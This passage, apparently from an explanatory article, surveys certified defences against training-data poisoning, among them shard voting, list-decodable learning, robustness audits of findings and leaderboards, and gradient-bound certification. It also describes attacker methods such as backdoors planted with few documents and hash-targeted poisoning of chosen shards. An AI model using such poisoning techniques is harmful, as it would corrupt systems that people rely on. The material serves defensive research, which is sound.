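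Lee and colleagues also warn that an attack might succeed over many training steps by biasing each one only slightly. This is worth taking seriously because Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and so few poisoned documents may barely change the average gradient over the whole corpus.

### When most records are bad

If honest records are a minority, no estimator can guarantee a single good answer. Suppose the honest records make up 30 per cent of a set of table measurements and cluster around 120 cm. The adversary can add two groups of the same size, one around 80 cm and one around 160 cm, and all three groups look equally genuine.

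A learner can still return all three values and guarantee that one of them is close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning. Balcan and colleagues introduced it, and Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant developed it in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016). If a fraction α of the records is honest, the list may need about 1/α entries, because the adversary can make that many groups of the same size. Returning a list is a partial form of abstention, since the learner rules out nearly every possible answer but doesn't choose among the rest.

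A learner can use a few trusted records to choose among the candidate answers. In semi-verified learning, as Charikar and colleagues define it, the learner also receives a small number of records known to come from the honest source. Three trusted measurements of 119, 121 and 122 cm would rule out the candidates of 80 and 160 cm.

In many dimensions, the trusted records may be far too few to estimate the average by themselves. With 10,000 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, the mean of ten trusted records is typically about 32 from the truth. Suppose the list contains two candidates 20 apart, one of them nearly correct. We can choose between them using only the trusted records' positions along the line that joins them. On that line, the mean of ten records is typically off by only 0.3, while the halfway point is about 10 from the truth, so the choice is almost certain to be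 right.

However, the selected answer can be no more accurate than the best candidate on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced inaccurate lists, so the answers selected from them were inaccurate too. When that paper appeared, the best way to combine trusted and untrusted records was still an open question. The method also depends completely on the trusted records. An attacker who can plant records among them can control which candidate is selected.

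### From an average to a single answer

A limit on an average is sometimes enough to answer a particular question. If at most two of the ten table measurements are wrong, the median of the correct ones is at most 121 cm, so by that measure the table fits into an alcove 125 cm wide. If the alcove is 120.2 cm wide, we can't tell whether the table fits, because the median could be above or below that width within its range of 119.5 to 121 cm.

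A limit on an error rate is less helpful because it doesn't show which answers are wrong. A limit of 7 per cent allows up to 70 wrong answers in 1,000. Without poison, the digit classifier made about 10 mistakes per 1,000 cases, so the certificate doesn't rule out an attacker causing about 60 more. Those could include the one particular digit the attacker cares about.

We can infer even less about individual answers from the limits on gradient error. A network's answer depends on thousands of successive averages, and the small errors permitted in each can add up in a direction the attacker chose. To certify one answer, we need a proof about that answer, which is easier to get from a vote among separately trained models than from a better averaging method.

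## How does a vote among separately trained models certify an answer?

We can certify a neural network's answer by training many networks on separate parts of the corpus, taking a vote among them, and calculating how many votes a given number of corrupted records could change. We don't need to trace how the corruption spreads through training.

### One record, one shard

Levine and Feizi call their version of this idea Deep Partition Aggregation. It has three steps:

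1. Calculate a number from the contents of each record with a fixed formula, called a hash function, and use it to assign the record to one of *k* disjoint shards. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by *k* and take the remainder.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Give each new case to all *k* models and return the answer with the most votes. If there is a tie, return whichever answer comes first in a fixed list.

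The hash must depend only on the record itself. If the first thousand records went to shard 1, the next thousand to shard 2 and so on, a record inserted at the beginning would push one record across each boundary and change every shard. With such a hash, an insertion or deletion changes only one shard, so at most one model's vote can change.

The models must not share anything else that depends on the whole corpus. Levine and Feizi adapted published code that scaled each image with constants calculated from all the images. A single poisoned record could have slightly affected every model this way, so they changed the code to calculate the constants within each shard. They also sorted the records and fixed the random seeds so that an unchanged shard always produced the same model.

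In the worst case, each insertion or deletion hits a different shard and switches its model from the leading answer to the runner-up. It then closes the gap by two, as an altered vote does, whereas in a direct vote among records it would close the gap by only one. If the leader has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, the certified radius is therefore

⌊(V₁ − V₂ − *t*) / 2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down, and *t* is 0 if the leader wins ties and 1 if the runner-up does. When there are several rivals, the radius is the smallest value that the formula gives for any of them.

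If 50 models vote 34 to 16, the lead is 18, and 9 insertions or deletions can produce a 25–25 tie. The radius is 9 if the leader wins ties and 8 if it doesn't.

A replacement counts as two changes because the new contents usually have a different hash, so the old version disappears from one shard and the new version appears in another. The models trained on those two shards may both switch their votes. After four replacements, the vote in the example is at worst 26 to 24, so the answer stays the same however ties are broken. A fifth replacement could make the vote 24 to 26.

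Insertions and deletions count equally, so the same radius applies to records an attacker has already inserted. The certificate also covers backdoors, provided the models vote on the input with the trigger in it.

### More shards, weaker models

The radius cannot exceed half the number of shards, so a large radius requires many shards. But more shards leave fewer records to train each model. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle (CIFAR-10), and 43 kinds of German traffic sign (GTSRB). The median radius in the table is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of all test images still have a correct, certified answer.

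| Images | Shards | Average images per shard | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
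| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Voting can make up for very weak models. The average MNIST model, trained on only 20 images, is wrong slightly more than half the time, yet the vote is right on 93 per cent of images. The mistakes are spread over nine wrong digits, so the right digit usually gets the most votes. On the traffic signs, however, going from 50 to 100 shards halves the accuracy of each model, and the median radius falls from 20 to 4.

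The median radius shows only part of the trade-off in choosing the number of shards. On CIFAR-10, 250 shards have a lower median radius than 50 because barely half of their answers are right even before an attack, but they protect better against larger attacks. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports the share of test images that keep a correct answer. With 50 shards, that share falls from 46.4 per cent at ten changes to 19.4 per cent at 20, while with 250 shards it falls from 44.3 to 34.0 per cent. The better choice depends on the size of the attack, which the operator doesn't know in advance.

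Another drawback, according to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, is that an operator may have to store thousands of models, run all of them on every new case, and collect thousands of times as much data as one model needs. Training takes less time than the number of models suggests because each shard is small. By Levine and Feizi's timings, one graphics processor can train the 50 CIFAR-10 models in about 75 minutes and the 1,000 models in about five hours.

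The shortage of data is worst when few records have labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies sharding to networks of linked items, only some of which have labels. On one such dataset, Cora-ML, using 100 shards reduced accuracy to just over 20 per cent. Further training on predicted labels generally restored it to 70 to 80 per cent. When an attacker could corrupt links as well as labels, the method could typically use only about ten shards and certified almost nothing against even one corrupted label or link.

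### Overlapping shards and a second round

Finite Aggregation, the method in Wang and colleagues' paper, lets shards overlap. It splits the corpus into *k* × *d* small pieces and trains *k* × *d* models, giving each piece to *d* of them. Each model still trains on 1/*k* of the corpus, and each record still reaches 1/*k* of the models. The improvement comes from checking the current votes of the models that a record reaches.

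With *k* = 50 and *d* = 16, a record can affect 16 of the 800 models. If all 16 vote for the leader, corrupting the record can reduce the lead by 32. If ten vote for the leader, four for the runner-up and two for other answers, it can reduce the lead by at most 22, because switching the ten to the runner-up reduces it by 20, switching the two reduces it by 2, and the other four already vote for the runner-up. The answer is certified if the leader would still win after the sum of the largest reductions that the attacker's budget allows.

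Run-Off Election, by Rezaei and colleagues, lets models that voted for neither of the two leading answers help choose between them. Image classifiers normally give every possible answer a score, so a model that votes for "frog" also scores "cat" and "dog". The first round selects the two answers with the most votes. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

For example, suppose 20 of 50 models vote for "cat", 14 for "dog" and 16 for other animals, and "cat" wins ties. In an ordinary vote, "cat" is certain to win only if at most three models change their votes. If 12 of the other 16 models prefer "cat" to "dog", "cat" wins the second round 32 to 18 and would still beat "dog" after seven changes. But an attacker could also lift two rivals above "cat" in the first round, or replace "dog" with an opponent that does better against "cat". The certificate calculates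 the minimum number of changes for each route and uses the lowest.

The next table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images for which each method's answer is both correct and certified. Each model trains on about a fiftieth of the training data. In the last row, 16 models train on each of 50 separate shards, and the method averages the scores of each group of 16 before the election.

| Method | Models | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
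|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shards, one vote | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| Overlapping shards, one vote | 800 | 60.6% | 48.9% | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| Overlapping shards, run-off | 800 | 61.7% | 51.2% | 37.1% | 22.1% |
| Separate shards, averaged scores, run-off | 800 | 61.9% | 52.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |

Most of the gains are modest, and overlapping shards with *d* = 16 require 16 times as many models. A run-off requires almost no extra computation. Rezaei and colleagues trained the models for 250 separate shards in about three hours, compared with 47 hours for the overlapping shards.

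Their largest reported gain, nearly 28 percentage points over Finite Aggregation, comes from averaging 32 models per shard, which raised the CIFAR-10 figure for 20 changes from 27.5 to 47.6 per cent. On the traffic signs, going from 16 to 32 models changed the results by less than half a point, so the CIFAR-10 jump needs independent confirmation. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) still describe voting over shards as the state of the art against general poisoning.

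### Random subsets

Some methods train each model on a random sample of the corpus instead of a fixed shard. In bagging, which Jia, Cao and Gong certified, the same record can appear in a sample more than once. The certified answer is the one that would win if a separate model were trained on each possible sample. Nobody can train that many models, so the operator estimates the vote from a limited number, which gives the certificate a small chance of being wrong.

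Random sampling slightly reduces the share of models an attacker can affect, because several corrupted records may fall into the same sample. Levine and Feizi consider a corpus of 60,000 records with 200 corrupted labels, where each model uses 50 labels. A random sample has a 15.4 per cent chance of including a corrupted label, while at most 16.7 per cent of shards can contain one.

Fixed shards have done better in practice than random selection. Wang and colleagues report that fixed shards certify over 46 per cent of CIFAR-10 images against ten inserted records and about 34 per cent against 20, using the better number of shards for each. Random selection certifies less than 40 per cent and less than 25 per cent respectively, with a 0.1 per cent chance of error. A service that answers questions indefinitely accumulates more chances of error. The comparison is inexact because the random methods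 address a somewhat more general threat model.

Randomness is more useful against attackers who can make only small alterations. An ordinary vote over shards counts a photograph with one slightly changed pixel as a complete replacement. Rose and Oprea combine random sampling with noise, which they add to the sampled records, their labels and the new case. Many samples contain no corrupted records, and in the others the noise partly hides the alterations. To certify an answer, they bound how far such an attacker can shift the probabilities of the possible noisy corpora, then calculate the smallest lead the answer could have within that bound. If that lead is positive, the attacker cannot change the answer.

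### One budget for many answers

The certificates so far treat each test case separately, as if the attacker could use the whole budget on it. But an attacker poisons the corpus only once, and the records that change one answer may not change another. A collective certificate accounts for this by bounding how many answers a single attack can change.

Suppose five models answer three questions, and each question gets three correct votes and two votes for the same wrong answer. The correct votes come from models 1, 2 and 3 on the first question, models 3, 4 and 5 on the second, and models 1, 2 and 4 on the third. One poisoned shard could reverse any one of the answers, so none has a certificate of its own. But no model votes correctly on all three questions, so one poisoned shard can reverse at most two answers. At least one will still be correct, although we don't know which.

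Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of guarantee for a single insertion or deletion. With 50 separate shards on CIFAR-10, individual certificates covered 67.9 per cent of test images, and the collective certificate guaranteed 68.8 per cent accuracy. The difference was below one percentage point in all their tests and zero on MNIST. Their method for calculating the collective figure is slow, and these results don't show the difference for larger attacks. Chen and colleagues (2022) studied collective guarantees for bagging at about the same time.

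### When only the labels can be wrong

If an attacker can change labels but nothing else, the images are trustworthy. Levine and Feizi's label-only method therefore sorts the images by their pixel values and deals them out to the shards in turn. A changed label can't move an image to another shard, so it affects only one shard. Each model can also start from visual features learned from all the images without their labels, then learn the labels in its own shard.

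With 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10, this raises the accuracy of a single model from 23.2 to 75.8 per cent, and the vote is right on 89.0 per cent of images. The median radius is 392 changed labels, whereas the general method could certify fewer than half of the images against even one change.

Levine and Feizi apply an extreme version of this idea to handwritten 1s and 7s. An algorithm first sorts the unlabelled images into two clusters, so the labels are needed only to identify which cluster contains the 1s. Each of the 13,007 labels counts as one vote. The method classifies 95.5 per cent of test images correctly, and those answers stay the same even if an attacker changes 5,952 of the labels (45.8 per cent). The guarantee would not hold if the attacker could also add or alter images, because the clusters might change.

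Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) certify labels by another method, randomized smoothing. They take the answer that most models would give if each label were flipped at random with a fixed probability before training. Suppose there are two possible labels and the probability of a flip is 30 per cent. If an attacker changes one label, any particular noisy corpus becomes at most 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as probable, so an answer with less than 3/14 of the votes can't reach one half. A leading answer with more than 11/14 of the votes, about 79 per cent, therefore keeps its majority.

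For linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues can calculate the result without training on noisy copies. Their median radius on CIFAR-10 was 175 changed labels, compared with 392 for the best vote over shards. On MNIST it was under 200, compared with 645.

The certificates for shards treat one changed label as enough to switch a model, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3 and the leader wins ties. The usual formula gives a radius of 2. But if each of the seven leading models would switch only after 20 of its labels had changed, an attacker would need 60 changes to switch three of them, so the true radius would be 59. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand, then find the combination of models that an attacker could switch with the fewest label changes to overturn the vote.

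In one CIFAR-10 test, this method certified answers against a median of 219 changed labels with ten shards, and 173 with 1,000 shards. These medians cover only correctly classified images, and the models differ from Levine and Feizi's, so we can't compare them directly with the figure of 392. The advantage of few shards depended on strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training records. With very weak regularisation, adding shards initially helped.

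The calculations are exact or nearly exact for infinitely wide networks, which real networks only approximate. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found that a single model trained on the whole corpus could have higher certified accuracy than a vote. Splitting the corpus may therefore be unnecessary or harmful when we can analyse a robust model directly.

### How much corruption could any method survive?

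Suppose a corpus contains *N* records, and the most efficient learner needs *n* clean records to answer a particular question reliably. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that no method can tolerate more than about *N*/*n* corrupted records, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that if one record in *n* is corrupt, a sample just large enough to learn from will contain one corrupted record on average.

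If the conjecture is right, voting over shards is close to the best possible method. With 50,000 records and *n* = 1,000, the data is enough for 50 shards. If 40 models are right and ten agree on a wrong answer, the radius is about 15, which is within a constant factor of 50. The best way to increase the radius would then be to find models that learn from fewer records, which would allow more shards. Wang and colleagues did this by training on randomly altered copies of the images as well as the originals. At similar levels of certified accuracy, the size of the tolerated attack roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs.

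They prove the conjecture for two simple kinds of task. In one, the learner must memorise *m* unrelated facts, all equally common in the corpus. It needs about *m* records before it is likely to have seen a particular fact. An attacker who alters about one record in *m* can rewrite every record of that fact, so no method can recover it. In the other task, the learner can already sort records into groups and only has to learn each group's name. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) also lists these two cases as rigorously proved.

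Wang and colleagues present a third case, in which each class follows a bell curve, as further confirmation, but their result there is weaker than the conjecture. They show that a learner needs at least a certain number of records and that an attack of the corresponding size succeeds. This establishes the conjectured limit only if that number of records is also enough for the learner.

Taken literally, the conjecture is too pessimistic for questions with very noisy labels. Suppose the labels for a yes-or-no question are right 51 per cent of the time. A learner needs about 1,100 labels to answer correctly three times in four, so for a million labels the conjecture suggests a limit of around 900 corrupted records. But the right answer leads by about 20,000 votes, so reversing the majority takes about 10,000 alterations. The discrepancy grows without limit as the labels approach an even split,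 so no constant factor can remove it.

The conjecture may also overstate the effect of attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, because it considers one test case at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* points out that the same poisoned records may not be able to affect many cases at once.

### Facts that few records mention

The memorisation task helps answer the objection that a rare fact appears in too few shards to win a vote. Suppose a corpus of 50,000 records is split into 50 shards, and only five records mention that a certain drug is dangerous with grapefruit. At most five models learn this, and the other 45 have to guess. If those 45 all answer "no danger", the false answer wins by 45 votes to 5, with a certified radius of at least 19. A single model trained on the whole corpus might have learned the fact from those five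 records.

Some of this vulnerability is unavoidable. An attacker who can replace all five records controls everything in the corpus about the interaction, so no method that relies only on the corpus can protect the true answer. But splitting the corpus makes the vote get the answer wrong even when every record is correct.

Letting models abstain when they have no relevant records can reduce the problem. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues use a model that votes only if its shard contains an image similar enough to the new one. If the 45 uninformed models abstain in the grapefruit example, the true answer wins five votes to none.

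Its radius is still 2, because an attacker can insert false records into three of the five informed shards and change their models' votes. An attacker who knows the hash function and the corpus can easily find those shards, then vary an irrelevant detail in each false record until the hash assigns it to the intended shard. Two more true records, each in a different uninformed shard, would raise the radius to 3. Adding records on other subjects, even a million of them, would not change it.

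## Would a single model or statistical result survive changes to its data?

Voting among shards certifies only systems designed to use it. Most statistical findings, and most models in use, come from a single analysis of all the data. To certify such a result, we have to work out how much changes to the records could affect it.

### How few records can reverse a finding?

In a trial in Mexico, researchers gave some communities greater access to small loans and compared business profits across 16,561 households. The estimated effect on profit was −4.5, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 5.9, so the trial found no clear effect. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) showed that dropping a single household makes the estimate positive. Dropping 15 households, less than 0.1 per cent of the total, raises it to 7.0 with a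 standard error of 2.5, which is a statistically significant benefit.

There are about 1.5 × 10⁵¹ ways to choose 15 of these households, so nobody could find the right ones by trying every set. Broderick and colleagues use an approximation instead:

1. Give every record a weight of 1, and calculate how quickly the result would change if the weight of one record changed slightly. This rate, ψ, is the record's influence.
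2. Estimate the effect of dropping a group of records by adding up their influences and reversing the sign.
3. Sort the records by influence and select the *k* whose removal should move the result furthest in the chosen direction.
4. Drop those records and repeat the original analysis.

For a plain average of *N* numbers, the influence of a number *x* is (*x* − mean)/*N*, so the estimated change from dropping *x* is (mean − *x*)/*N*. The true change is (mean − *x*)/(*N* − 1), so with 1,000 numbers the estimate is 0.1 per cent too small. The approximation is usually good when the dropped share is small, and it works for many kinds of analysis.

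If the repeated analysis in step 4 gives the opposite result, the finding is certainly fragile. If it doesn't, another set of the same size might still reverse the finding.

Statistical significance does little to ensure that a result would survive the removal of a small share of the data. Broderick and colleagues re-examined a study of 23,741 people in Oregon, where a lottery had decided who could apply for public health insurance. The study found improvements on seven measures of health, most of them highly significant. Dropping about half a per cent of the records was enough to reverse the sign of the estimated effect on most measures, and dropping ten records could make one result non-significant. Other findings were much harder to overturn. In a Mexican study of cash payments, reversing one estimated benefit for poor households required dropping 697 records, or 6.6 per cent.

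Collecting more data doesn't necessarily protect a result against the removal of a few records. The standard error is σ/√*N*, where σ measures the noise in the data and *N* is the number of records, so it shrinks as the corpus grows. But dropping the most influential 1 per cent of records typically moves an estimate by about 0.027σ, whatever the size of the corpus. With a million records, an effect of 0.01σ is ten standard errors from zero and very unlikely to be due to chance, yet dropping the right 1 per cent would still reverse it.

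Dropping records tests a finding against planted records, but not against records that somebody altered or removed. Broderick and colleagues treat failure as a reason to doubt that a finding would hold in a slightly different population, but they don't recommend discarding every finding that fails.

### Ruling out a small set of decisive records

The influence approximation can miss fragility even in a simple regression. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 1,000 points that follow a line with a slope of −1, plus one point a million units away along both axes. The distant point pulls the fitted line very close to it, which changes the slope to nearly +1. Dropping that point restores the slope of −1. But the approximation calculates a point's influence partly from its distance to the fitted line, which is almost zero for the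 distant point. It therefore selected one of the original 1,000 points to drop and wrongly predicted that the slope's sign would not change.

Outliers can also mask one another's effects. In a second test, ten distant points among 1,010 changed the slope from −0.99 to 0.52. Dropping any one of them barely moves the fitted line because the other nine remain, so the sum of their separate effects greatly underestimates their joint effect. A greedy method, which repeatedly drops the most influential record and reruns the analysis, passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests. They found no realistic case in which it fails, although researchers have constructed artificial ones. That is reassuring about accidental errors, but an attacker has no reason to plant records in a realistic pattern.

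Proving that no small set of records can reverse a finding requires a different kind of calculation, which is easy when the finding is a difference between two averages, as in the loan trial. Deleting *k* records raises the difference most when the deletions remove the lowest profits from the group with loans and the highest from the group without. An analyst can find the maximum quickly and exactly by sorting the profits and trying every way of dividing the *k* deletions between the groups.

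*Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (2022) looks for the smallest number of records whose removal reduces a regression coefficient to zero, and allows the removal of part of a record. Allowing fractions can only make this easier, so if fractional removals adding up to 20 records are not enough, removing 20 whole records is not enough either. The computation required grows steeply with the number of variables. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, tested general-purpose optimisation software and found it useful for regressions with few variables, but showing that no small set of records could overturn a result was still a serious computational problem in three or more dimensions.

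The same kind of audit can apply to a single prediction. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024) proposes measuring a prediction's brittleness by the smallest number of data points whose removal would move it across a decision boundary. If the calculation is exact, the certified radius against deletion is one less than that number.

### Rankings that depend on two votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. It gives each model a score, θ, chosen to fit the votes as well as possible. The probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

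1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − θ*ⱼ*)),

so equal scores mean an even chance. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the influence approximation to this and other rankings. They recalculated the scores after each set of deletions, so every reversal in the table is confirmed.

| Ranking | Judges | Comparisons | Deletions that change first place | Share |
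|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena's data made two preview versions of GPT-4 swap places in the ranking. In those votes, one of the two versions had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets have a large influence because the scoring formula gives them a very low probability, and fitting them requires lowering the favourite's score.

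The two GPT-4 versions had nearly equal scores, so the reversal is stronger evidence against reading meaning into first place than against the ranking as a whole. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, which may simply have larger gaps between their scores. None of the figures is a certificate of robustness, because the approximation might have missed a smaller set of data that would change the result.

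Developers use the same scoring formula to train reward models, which learn what people prefer from pairs of answers and then guide a language model's post-training. The study did not test whether a few preferences can change a reward model as easily as they change a ranking.

### Following every permitted corpus through training

No simple formula relates a neural network's answer to its training records, but training consists of many small steps, and we can bound the effect of corruption at each one. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* does this with a method called Abstract Gradient Training. The method gives a range for each parameter that is certain to contain the value that training on any corpus within the budget would produce, so it resembles the search for predictions that hold in every possible world.

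1. Start with the network's initial parameters. The attacker cannot influence these, so the lowest and highest possible values of each parameter are the same.
2. Take the next batch of records. For each record, calculate the lowest and highest gradient it could produce, given the current range of parameters and the changes an attacker may make to the record.
3. If at most *n* records in the batch can be corrupt, select the *n* whose corruption would raise the upper limit on the average gradient most. Do the same for the lower limit. Repeat this for every parameter.
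4. Update the range. Training subtracts the gradient multiplied by a learning rate α, so the new limits are

   θ_low − α × (highest gradient) and θ_high − α × (lowest gradient).

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends. Then calculate the range of scores that the network could give each possible answer. If the lowest score for one answer is above the highest score for every other, the answer is certified.

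An attacker who can write anything in a record could give it an enormous gradient, so the method must then clip each gradient to a maximum size κ. Replacing one record can then shift the average gradient in a batch of *b* by at most 2κ/*b*.

The attacker's budget of corrupt records applies to each batch. A certificate for *n* corrupt records per batch also covers *n* in the whole corpus, but it is pessimistic in that case because it allows for *n* corrupt records in every batch.

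The most informative test used medical scans of the retina. The researchers trained a network to distinguish normal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out a rare abnormality called drusen. They then trained only its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen and might be poisoned. When the attacker could change only labels, this additional training was guaranteed to improve accuracy as long as fewer than about 600 labels per batch could be wrong, or 20 per cent of the drusen scans. When the attacker could instead change each input value by up to 0.02, the limit was about 500 scans per batch.

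This guarantee assumes the earlier training data were clean. In a similar test, the researchers trained a network to predict steering angles from road videos, then adjusted its final layers on a new video with possibly corrupt labels. The certificate covers only the adjustment, so it would not protect against a backdoor planted in pretraining.

In a direct comparison on handwritten digits with possibly wrong labels, voting among 3,000 models trained on separate shards of the data gave stronger certificates than Abstract Gradient Training. Abstract Gradient Training never certified more than the vote, and it did better than randomized smoothing only when few labels could be wrong. Its advantage is that it analyses one ordinary network, and it usually takes less than twice as long as normal training.

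### Why the bounds loosen as training lengthens

The calculated range can grow much faster than the true one. For example, suppose a model with one parameter learns the average of its records by moving a tenth of the way towards the average of each batch. If the parameter starts at 10 and corruption can put each batch average anywhere from 10 to 11, the true parameter always stays within that range.

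The gradient here is the parameter minus the batch average. After the first step, the parameter's true range and the range calculated by Abstract Gradient Training are both 10 to 10.1. After the second, the true range is 10 to 10.19, but the calculated range is 9.99 to 10.2. To reach 9.99, the parameter would have to be 10 when the step begins and 10.1 when the gradient is calculated. This can't happen in a real training run, but the method allows it because it stores only the limits of the range and doesn't require the two values to match.

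If *w* is the current width of the range, the true width after the next step is 0.9*w* + 0.1, but the calculated width is 1.1*w* + 0.1. Over many steps, the true width approaches 1 while the calculated width grows exponentially.

| Training steps | True width | Calculated width |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.59 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 116 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 13,780 |

The bounds tend to be looser for larger networks, partly because Step 3 selects the worst *n* records separately for each parameter, although a real attacker must choose one set for all of them. Higher learning rates also tend to loosen the bounds, while larger batches tighten them by diluting the corrupt records. Useful certificates therefore often require larger batches or fewer passes through the corpus than developers would normally choose.

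*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) prevents much of this growth by solving each training step exactly. For every parameter, it finds the lowest and highest values the step could produce while tracking how all the quantities within the step depend on one another. In the one-parameter example, this gives the true width every time. The method can also handle detailed threat models, such as one in which values may be too low but never too high.

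Lorenz and colleagues' method requires solving two optimisation problems per parameter at every step, or 20,000 per step for a network with 10,000 parameters. It also keeps only a separate range for each parameter between steps, so it still loses the relationships between parameters.

### Exact proofs and learned barriers

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, eliminate the remaining looseness by treating all of training as one optimisation problem. Each record has a variable that is 1 if the attacker changes the record and 0 otherwise, and these variables may add up to at most *n*. Further equations describe every training step and the final network's outputs. A solver then searches for the corruption that does the most damage. If it finishes, it has found the worst permitted attack and proved that none is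 worse. A failure to certify then means that a successful attack exists, whereas with the looser methods there might not be one.

Exact certification is practical only for very small models, and Sosnin and colleagues report it for small linear ones. Each unit in a network needs its own on-off variable for every record at every training step, so training 100 units for 100 steps on batches of 100 records requires a million variables. In the worst case, the time needed grows exponentially with their number.

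The proof also covers only one random seed, with fixed initial parameters and a fixed order of records. A corrupted record must occupy the same place in that order as the original. Retraining the model with another seed requires a new proof.

Sosnin and colleagues describe their framework as the first exact certification for ordinary gradient training. Sabanayagam and colleagues had already claimed the first exact certificate against poisoning for neural networks in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*. Both claims can be true, because the earlier method covers only wrong labels and relies on a mathematical description of networks that is exact only at infinite width.

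Barrier certificates, an idea from control engineering, remove the need to calculate the worst case. A barrier is a function that assigns a number to every setting of a model's parameters. The number must be negative at the start of training and positive for every setting that gives the unwanted answer, and no permitted training step may take it from negative to positive. If all three conditions hold, corruption within the budget cannot produce the unwanted answer.

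Finding such a function by hand is infeasible for a neural network, but a second network can learn one from sample training runs on corrupted corpora. This can work for models much too large for an exact solver. However, sample runs check the third condition only for the corruptions they include, so the guarantee is probabilistic. For example, if a finished barrier passes for all 1,000 new corruptions drawn at random, we can be 99.9 per cent confident that it would fail for fewer than 0.7 per cent of corruptions drawn in the same way.

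That is good evidence about accidental errors if the random corruptions resemble them. But an attacker may search for the 0.7 per cent of exceptions. Exact certification has no such exceptions, so the choice is between a complete proof for a tiny model and a statistical one for a larger model.

### A guarantee from differential privacy

Differential privacy adds randomness to a calculation to limit what its output can reveal about any one person's record. This also limits how much a corrupt record can affect the output. A training procedure satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if altering one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. These bounds multiply, so altering *k* records changes the probability by a factor of at most e^(*k*ε).

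To train a network this way, developers usually clip each record's gradient and add random noise to the average. Clipping limits how much one record can change the model, and the noise hides much of the remaining effect.

If a procedure with ε = 0.1 produces a model that answers X in 95 per cent of training runs, an attacker who alters ten records can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e, about 2.72. All other answers together then have a probability of at most 0.05 × 2.72, or 0.14, so X has a probability of at least 0.86 and is still the most probable answer. Applying the factor directly to X gives a much weaker lower bound of 0.95/2.72, or 0.35.

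By the same reasoning, X still has a probability above one half after any 23 alterations, since 0.05 × e^2.3 is just under 0.5. If X had started with a probability of 0.6, the radius would be only 2. The more consistently the procedure gives the same answer on the original data, the more alterations the certificate covers.

These probabilities describe repeated training runs, but a particular model comes from one run and may be among the few that give a different answer. Estimating the 0.95 probability also requires training many models, which removes much of the advantage over a vote.

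A small ε requires a lot of noise, which reduces accuracy unless the corpus is large. With ε = 8, one altered record could change a probability by a factor of almost 3,000, so the guarantee would be worthless for the 95 per cent answer. Most practical methods for training networks satisfy only a weaker form of differential privacy, which allows a small additional change in probability that grows with *k*.

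### When the attacker can watch and react

An attacker who can watch a system learn from its users can wait to submit false data until it will have the most effect. For example, an online marketplace might keep a risk score between 0 and 100 for each seller and suspend anyone whose score passes 60. Each new report moves the score a tenth of the way towards the reported value. Honest reports about one seller average 50, but the score fluctuates.

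A false report of 100 raises a score of 50 to only 55. If the score has drifted up to 56, the same report raises it to 60.4 and the marketplace suspends the seller. An attacker who can watch the score can wait until it is high enough, but one who must choose the timing in advance would probably miss the opportunity. A certificate that a single false report cannot cause a suspension at any time would have to show that honest reports never push the score above about 55.5.

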